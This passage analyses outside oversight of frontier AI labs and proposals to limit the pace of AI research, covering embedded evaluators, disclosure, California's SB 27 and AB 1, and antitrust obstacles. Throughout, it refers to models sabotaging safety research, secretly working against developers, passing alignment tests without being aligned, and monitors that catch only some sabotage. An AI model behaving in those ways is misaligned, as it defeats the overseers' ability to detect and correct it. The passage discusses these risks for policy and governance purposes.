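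Accenture, the consulting company, has a broader job. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, so Accenture has more to lose than METR if it annoys Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

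OpenAI has chosen narrower projects. On November 16, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study AI systems. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

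Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo something in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

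Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the scheme falls short of what Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The difference is large for studying pace, because an evaluator who can examine one training run in depth may learn a lot about that run but very little about how many others are under way or how soon the next model will follow.

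### The first tests of publication

METR published two reports on Anthropic in the weeks after the October announcement. It began both under older terms, so neither is a clear test of the new ones.

In the first review, on October 20, METR assessed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report that deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from such models was low, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

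METR had read the private version of the Risk Report, which included past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitors responded. These cases led METR to think that sabotage of safety research was more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. The redactions would have left a careful reader of the public version too reassured. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the things it had removed.

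The second report came on November 5 and dealt directly with the pace of research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, a much broader category than those agreed in the October terms. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, saying that other developers could use it to go faster. McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check.

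METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether the findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders have already proposed other explanations for the public benchmark scores, but they can't do this for the removed evidence because they haven't seen it.

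The October terms might have produced a slightly fuller report. Anthropic would have had to place each cut in an agreed category, and METR could have said publicly that a particular cut was unjustified. But Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and it decides what belongs in each category, so it might still have cut much of the same evidence.

Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems for the November study. The six people with company computers should be able to look up much of what the November team had to request.

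### What outsiders need to know

If companies are going to withhold some information, it helps to know which parts outsiders need most. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. The list also covers models sold to the public, since they can shape their successors too. The table shows selected items from the list and how each bears on the pace of research.

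| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | Bearing on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; how much of the computing power for running AI internally goes to these models | Jumps in ability before release, and a shift towards automated research |
| Use | The models' tasks; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How much of the research loop runs without people |
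| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors | Whether safeguards are keeping up |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | What would make the company slow down or stop |

The share of changes that a human expert reviews is probably the most useful single figure for tracking recursive self-improvement. If it fell from 90 percent to 30 percent in six months, an outsider would know, even without seeing the code, to ask whether the company had found a better way to check the work or had gained speed by checking less.

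Charnock and colleagues also consider the harm that disclosure can do. If a company announced that it was shifting a lot of computing power to internal AI work, its rivals might do the same, which could speed up the race that disclosure was meant to help slow. Rivals might also learn of a large training run long before the resulting model went on sale. The paper therefore proposes that companies publish rough summaries, delay some details, and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Companies would report test scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

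Embedded evaluators fit this scheme well, because they can see the sensitive figures and publish a summary. Anthropic's six evaluators could in principle answer nearly every question in the table, since it hardly mentions model architecture, the main technical subject closed to them. 春夏冬 reports that in September Anthropic published an estimate that AI was leading 26 percent of its research and development and doing none of it fully autonomously, and that the company expected outsiders to verify such figures. Whether AI "led" a piece of work is partly a matter of judgement, so it would help for someone outside the company to judge it from the same records.

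Access is useful only to people who know what to do with it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. A bank knows more about its risks than outsiders do, so supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, where they may notice a danger to the public in time to act.

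The comparison fairly describes what the outsiders see, but it works much less well for what they can do. American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its executives. It can also limit a bank's growth. In 2018, after a series of scandals, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until 2025.

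METR could not do anything like this. If its team concluded that Anthropic's research was advancing faster than its safeguards, it could tell the company and then the public, but Anthropic could still continue the research.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank supervisors, gets nearly all its funding from fees that banks pay. It is still less dependent on the banks than Accenture is on Anthropic, because a bank can't stop paying when it dislikes an examiner's findings. Senior examiners also have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. METR dealt openly with a similar conflict of interest on its November team, but no law required it to.

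METR has a right to publish that bank examiners lack, since their reports and ratings are confidential. Secrecy can let problems continue even where supervisors have strong powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors that hardly anyone outside knew about. A published warning from METR would at least reach customers, investors and politicians. Combining METR's right to publish with an examiner's right to give orders would be stronger than either alone, but a contract with a company can't make the right to give orders irrevocable.

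### The case against METR as a check

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with an unqualified no. The essay appeared in September, a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but most of its objections concern METR itself.

The most serious criticism is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. The essay also describes financial links. METR accepts free use of companies' models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large donor whose main funders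 have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

Gyges adds that METR is far too small. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees. Six people work inside Anthropic, which has about 5,600 employees by LinkedIn's count, so there is roughly one evaluator for every 930 employees. Finally, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR's staff know this, and Gyges thinks it gives them a reason to be agreeable.

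*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics object to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. These critics may worry that the evaluators are too eager to find danger, whereas Gyges worries that they are too friendly to the company. The same evaluator could be too eager on some questions and too friendly on others.

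METR's account of its own approach answers some of this. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in the report concerned. It relies on donations, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much money, METR doesn't need free use of any single company's models to survive, and it could probably pay for much of that use if it wanted to remove the doubt. There is still the question of who the donors are and what they own.

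METR's published record is better evidence of its independence. In May, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In October, it attributed the low risk to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. In November, it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that the company said it had not. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have left these findings out. But in all three cases METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, and it may well have been right each time. Nobody has yet seen what METR would publish, or how Anthropic would respond, if METR thought the company should stop.

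The difference in staff numbers matters less than it seems, because evaluators don't have to watch everyone. They can sample records, choose the riskiest projects and use AI to search the rest. The November study took about 27 person-weeks. Six people working full time could do that much in under five weeks, fast enough to report on one model before the company finished the next. But six people can't also check every claim in a Risk Report, test the monitors and follow several training runs at once.

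METR largely agrees with Gyges about authority. It has said that it never meant to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight, and it wrote that the four-company exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any exaggeration comes mostly from other people comparing METR's work to a regulator's.

### Their effect on the pace of research

Under the published terms, no embedded evaluator has a vote on when a training run starts, how many agents work on research, or when a new model goes into internal use. Anthropic delayed its pre-training run and OpenAI paused some of its training, but neither company attributed its decision to an outside evaluator. The companies could have been responding to private advice, but the public evidence so far shows only that these reviewers report the pace of research, not that they set it.

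Outside reviewers can affect the pace of research indirectly. When a METR employee found holes in Anthropic's monitoring, managers had a reason to give the AI agents less freedom until someone fixed the holes. The same finding could also speed up research, since a company with better monitoring can run more agents with fewer people watching. This kind of safety work makes research safer at a given speed but doesn't determine the speed.

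Outside reviewers can influence pace more directly by checking promises. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new frontier models in research, an evaluator with access to the logs would only need to compare two dates and publish the result. That would make the promise more believable to rivals, who might then be more willing to make their own. A useful check of the six-week delay to pre-training would be harder, because the evaluator would also need to know what the chips were used for in the meantime. The check on computing power that Anthropic dropped from METR's November study addressed a closely related question.

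Some evaluators share these doubts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions about development. It proposes that companies state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass it. Her objection has less force for promises about pace, because checking whether a company waited 14 days doesn't require a mature science of alignment.

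## Limits that outsiders could enforce

No American law yet limits how fast a company may do AI research. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's leaders and IFP each proposed a way to limit it. On December 7, a California senator introduced a bill that would cap the share of its computing power that a company can use for research. These plans differ in what triggers the limit, who decides whether a company has reached it, what must then slow or stop, and what happens to a company that refuses.

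A hypothetical example shows how much the differences matter. Suppose that on March 1 a company finishes a model much better at AI research than its predecessor. Building the next model would take 180 days with the old model. The new one makes research 1.5 times as fast, so the work would take 120 days and finish on June 29. The company wants to use the new model for research immediately, but its monitoring catches only 70 percent of the sabotage attempts that its testers plant.

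### A waiting period for new models

Amodei outlined a possible federal law in his November essay. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and its most novel part is a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations, which Amodei considers unremarkable. The other extreme is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening in the process or understanding it. He thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to do.

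To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period. A company that has a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The company in the example could still use its old model for research during the wait, so the delay to the successor would be shorter than the wait itself. If the wait lasts W days and the new model makes research s times faster, the successor arrives later by

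delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait causes a 30-day delay if the model makes research 1.5 times faster. The table also covers a model that makes research ten times faster.

| Length of wait | Days to build the successor if the new model makes research 1.5 times faster | Days if it makes research 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 18 |
| 14 days | 125 | 31 |
| 60 days | 140 | 72 |
| 90 days | 150 | 99 |

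The rule places little burden on a company when its new model is a modest improvement and a heavy one when the improvement is huge, which suits a limit meant to stop a runaway loop. But someone has to decide what counts as "significantly greater", and a company might train a series of small updates that each fall short of it. Unless the agency extended the wait, it would also end on schedule even if the company's monitoring still caught only 70 percent of the sabotage.

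Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do, calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, six 14-day waits would delay the escape by 84 days at most. The delay would be only 28 days by the formula above if each model made research 1.5 times faster. Six 90-day waits could delay it by up to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them, but nobody outside Anthropic can make him do so or stop him from dropping the rule.

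*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of people from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior. This could slow research for longer than a two-week wait, though the company could also move them back. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse. That pause affects customers but does not in itself limit research.

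### Tests that could stop a training run

The rest of Amodei's outline, summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), would give outsiders more control than the waiting period does. A company would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and the law would create a power to block internal training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company whose model reached a capability threshold could not train or deploy it unless safety and security improved to match.

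In the example, a tester could refuse to let the new model work on research until the company improved the monitoring, whether that took a week or never happened. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on research, which would slow careful and careless companies equally. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he told readers he was open to both methods but more "enthusiastic" about blocking training, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

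Amodei suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. This appears to be the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where IFP wants to base its own plan. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Amodei has published an outline rather than a bill, so Congress would have to set the penalty for a company that trained a model during a pause.

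Amodei's position has changed quickly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed letting the government block their deployment if independent tests found unacceptable risks. The tests would have covered automated research, but the power to block deployment would not have applied to a model that a company kept for its own researchers, a gap that the November outline closes.

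Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. It would allow the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to block a model. A test like this works better for a model that can design a virus than for the one in the example, because faster research hurts nobody by itself and officials would have to show how it could lead to a disaster several steps later.

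Courts could also enforce caution. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its own value.

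### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman published a different idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that there should be limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. These limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

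This limits how capable AI becomes, whereas a waiting period limits how fast it gets there. If the company's new model in the example falls just below a threshold, the company can start using it in research on March 1 and have the successor ready in June. If that successor would cross the threshold, the company has to prove its safeguards are adequate before going further, and 70 percent detection might not be enough. But by then a poorly monitored model will have spent four months helping to build the successor. If the new model itself crosses the threshold, the company has to provide that proof in March.

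Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure for the thresholds, but Kaplan disputes this. Their two principles do not specify who would judge whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. The companies would have to agree on the limits, and a company that refused to join would face criticism but no penalty unless a government made the agreement law.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair as the proposal stands, because "evolving" limits can always be raised and nobody has defined "sufficient". But the same principles could become strict if someone outside the company judged the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same weakness, because OpenAI judges its own safeguards.

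### Moving chips to safer work

IFP's plan would give a company an incentive to move chips and staff to other work once its automated research passed a risk threshold. The company could use them for research that makes automation safer, or to spread the benefits of existing AI, for instance by serving more customers or developing applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

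The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year. CAISI could advise senior officials and companies directly, but IFP does not want to create a regulator that a government or a few large companies could misuse. IFP leaves open which research activities need pacing and whether the government should try to influence where the freed resources go.

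Suppose the guidelines in the example covered AI agents that choose their own experiments under monitoring that catches less than 90 percent of planted sabotage. The company uses a fifth of its chips for such agents. If it moved those chips to improving its monitors or serving customers, it might receive a tax credit. It could still use the new model for less risky research, such as fixing code, so the successor would probably arrive between June 29, the date if there were no limit, and August 28, the date if the company used only the old model.

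The company could also refuse and lose only the tax credit. An incentive works if it is worth more than the lead the company gives up, so a $100 million credit won't persuade managers who think a month's lead is worth $1 billion. IFP's plan is therefore easier to accept than a ban but less likely to stop the company most determined to race.

Any of these limits would be easier to enforce if outsiders could tell what a company's chips were doing. IFP proposes that government and industry form a consortium to develop the technology for this and build a fully verifiable data centre. Ideally, an inspector could then confirm how much computing power went to training without reading the company's code. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring large computing projects without the owner's help, which would matter most for an agreement with China. None of this technology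 would help much with a limit that took effect in the next few months.

### Promises to the White House

The most official existing arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

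On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for six companies, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will apply.

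Internal controls can cover research as well as products, so an auditor might examine how a company supervises its AI agents. But the announced commitments do not set a threshold at which research must slow, so the company in the example could continue even if an auditor reported its weak monitoring. A company that missed a deadline might lose government contracts or goodwill for breaking a public promise to the president, but it would not have broken a law.

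One of the six, Nvidia, mainly supplies chips to the others. Meta also joined, although Zuckerberg opposes a common pace for the industry. He could sign without changing his mind, since he accepts independent evaluation.

### Bills in Congress

Lexie White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress has not agreed on rules for frontier AI. Berkowitz reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Those measures would restrict research directly. The proposed federal law that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials demand information about models but would not set a pace for research.

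A stronger bill has a better chance of passing in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Their leader in the House of Representatives, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. They would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

A weak federal law could also cancel a strong state law, such as one in California, unless it let states set stricter rules. Some earlier proposals would have stopped states from regulating AI even though Congress had passed no rules of its own. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

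### Bills in California

California, where many of the frontier companies are based, adopted two laws in September 2026 that set standards for independent AI auditors. The governor's office called them the first such standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws do not yet require anyone to audit a model, and so far they restrict neither research nor releases. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the state will certify auditors and must have its full registry running by January 1, 2029.

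Two bills introduced on December 7 would go much further. The first is AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by California state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would place outside auditors in these companies and extend the state's rules to the development of models. State officials could also order a company to stop training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The auditors' role would be to supply evidence.

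The second bill, SB 27, is the clearest attempt so far to limit the pace of research by law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would begin on April 1, 2027:

- **A cap on research computing.** A company could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents.
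- **A waiting period.** For some time after the last change to a model's weights, the company could train it, test it, use it for safety and security, or serve it to customers, but not use it to automate frontier research.

The limits would apply to a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Legislators have not yet set the percentage or the length of the wait.

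The cap would affect the company in the example immediately, before it finished a new model. If the company uses 60 percent of its chips for research and the law allows 40 percent, its research chips would fall by a third. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, if people did all the work, the cap would shrink only the experiments and algorithms would improve about 18 percent more slowly, since the square root of two-thirds is about 0.82. If AI agents did all the work, the cap would shrink the labour too, and progress would slow by a third. But the company could recover some of the loss by buying more chips, because the law would limit only the share used for research.

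From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also restrict the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. Large developers would have to publish their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and surveys of how much AI speeds up their staff. A company that broke the rules could face a court order and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever was larger. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. The percentage matters because $1 million a day is $365 million a year for a single violation, and a company that valued its lead in the billions might pay that rather than comply.

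Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so they have a stake in it, but they also point out serious gaps. The cap and the wait cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model trained with slightly fewer operations may be better at research than the older, larger models a company could still use during a wait of several months. Companies would also choose how to count their operations, and independent checks of their reports wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Meanwhile, a startup could use a frontier company's newest model for AI research with no wait, and the results might reach the frontier company.

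The bill might also come too late. Most of the analysis's authors expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and one gives even odds of this by May. They think the bill might, quite optimistically, gain a year or so. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both bills in *RTFB*. He writes that a year earlier he would have worried that a law like SB 27 would be applied too badly or too aggressively, but he no longer thinks avoiding this risk is worth the delay. Another bill introduced on the same day, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

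The legislative session starts in earnest on January 4. California normally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses for a law to take effect as early as April, so the first date may be delayed even if the bill passes.

### Why rivals may not be able to agree

The companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but that might be illegal. The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, their customers would get worse products for a while, which might look a lot like a limit on output.

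Public safety is a weak defence for an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled on an engineering society's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

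Agreements to slow down technology have led to antitrust cases. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those cases concerned technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous. A cautious company lawyer would not rely on that difference, because a judge might not accept it.

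Competition law leaves AI companies several options. Any company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, so Altman was right that OpenAI didn't need an exemption before acting on safety. Rivals can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. They can also share safety research and probably agree on some testing standards. A chief executive who publicly promises to slow down if a named rival does the same takes a greater legal risk, because regulators might regard the promise as an invitation to collude. A panel of scientists that carried such promises between companies could become part of an illegal agreement.

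Laws like SB 27 avoid the antitrust problem because each company would be following state law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements, preferably with an official supervising them. Without supervision, companies might use the exemption to discuss prices or protect their lead.

### Who has the right to set the pace

Most of these ideas come from the people they would restrain, or from groups that want to slow those people down. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the force of government behind them, and he expects evaluators without it to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also doubts that evaluators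 on modest salaries would stay independent while working beside employees who earn far more, because he expects the best evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company.

Amodei answers part of this in his November outline. He now asks for a law that could be used to block training, wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and would leave companies exposed to lawsuits. These requests suggest that he wants more than industry self-regulation. But he does not answer Karpf's objection to letting the industry shape its own regulation, and the high threshold for harm in Anthropic's draft bill shows why that objection matters. Legislators can use a company's technical knowledge without adopting its wording. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

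Sacks makes the narrower charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's training pause partly meet his challenge to slow down voluntarily first. Amodei would also apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most startups the cost of testing. But a company can believe in a rule that also benefits it. The leading company gains if everyone slows down equally, because its lead lasts longer. Making companies wait before using new models in research would help the leader less, because it would lose the most by holding back a very strong model. Legislators should therefore judge each clause by which companies it would slow, and a voluntary delay doesn't show which ones those are.

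Other critics oppose slowing AI research at all. They fear losing the lead to China, and they argue that waiting does harm. If a cure comes a month later because a more capable model was delayed, some patients will suffer or die during that month. The evidence for a dangerous acceleration is also incomplete. IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, although METR later found one at Anthropic. A government with the power to stop training might also use it against companies it disliked.

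IFP replies that slowing one risky kind of research need not slow innovation as a whole. Chips taken away from AI agents could run existing models for doctors and biologists, who might benefit sooner from those than from the next model. IFP also warns that if a disaster happened first, frightened politicians might choose a much cruder limit, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. The danger of political abuse is a good reason to define triggers in advance and let companies appeal, but not to leave the decision to executives, who can also abuse power over a very capable AI.

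The disagreement is mostly about how likely runaway improvement is. A 30-day delay to every new model is mostly a waste if runaway improvement is very unlikely, and far too short if it is fairly likely, which is Häggström's view. A waiting period that slows research more when a model would speed it up more is a reasonable compromise, because it can be adopted without first agreeing on that likelihood.

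### What independent scientists could decide

The table shows whether each arrangement would cover research and what role it would give scientists who work for neither a company nor the government. A hearing means they can present evidence or advice, and a veto means research can't go ahead without their approval.

| Arrangement | Does it reach research? | Role of independent scientists |
|---|---|---|
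| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | A hearing; embedded evaluators could check the dates |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, including training and internal use | Possibly a veto, if Congress lets licensed testers block training |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, beyond each threshold | Not settled |
| IFP's plan | Yes, through incentives | A hearing, if CAISI consults them on its guidelines |
| White House commitments | They set no limit on it | A hearing, as outside auditors |
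| California's 2026 audit laws | No | None over research; they can apply for certification as auditors |
| AB 1 | Yes; officials could stop training in an emergency | A hearing, as auditors inside the company |
| SB 27 | Yes, from April 2027 | A hearing, mainly through independent checks from October 2028 |

No arrangement clearly gives independent scientists a vote alongside company directors or public officials. The licensed tester in Amodei's outline comes closest to having real authority, but even that role might go to a consulting company, and the tester's independence would depend on who chose it. If AI companies could pick any licensed tester, the testers that approved models quickly would win the most business. A government could prevent this by assigning testers to companies and paying them from a fee charged to the whole industry.

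Officials could also give scientists more influence without giving up the final decision. In the example, a small panel of scientists could review the monitoring results during the 60-to-90-day wait and recommend whether the agency should extend it. The law could keep the wait in force until the agency publicly answered the panel's objections. The agency could still overrule the scientists, but it would have to explain why it thought 70 percent was good enough.
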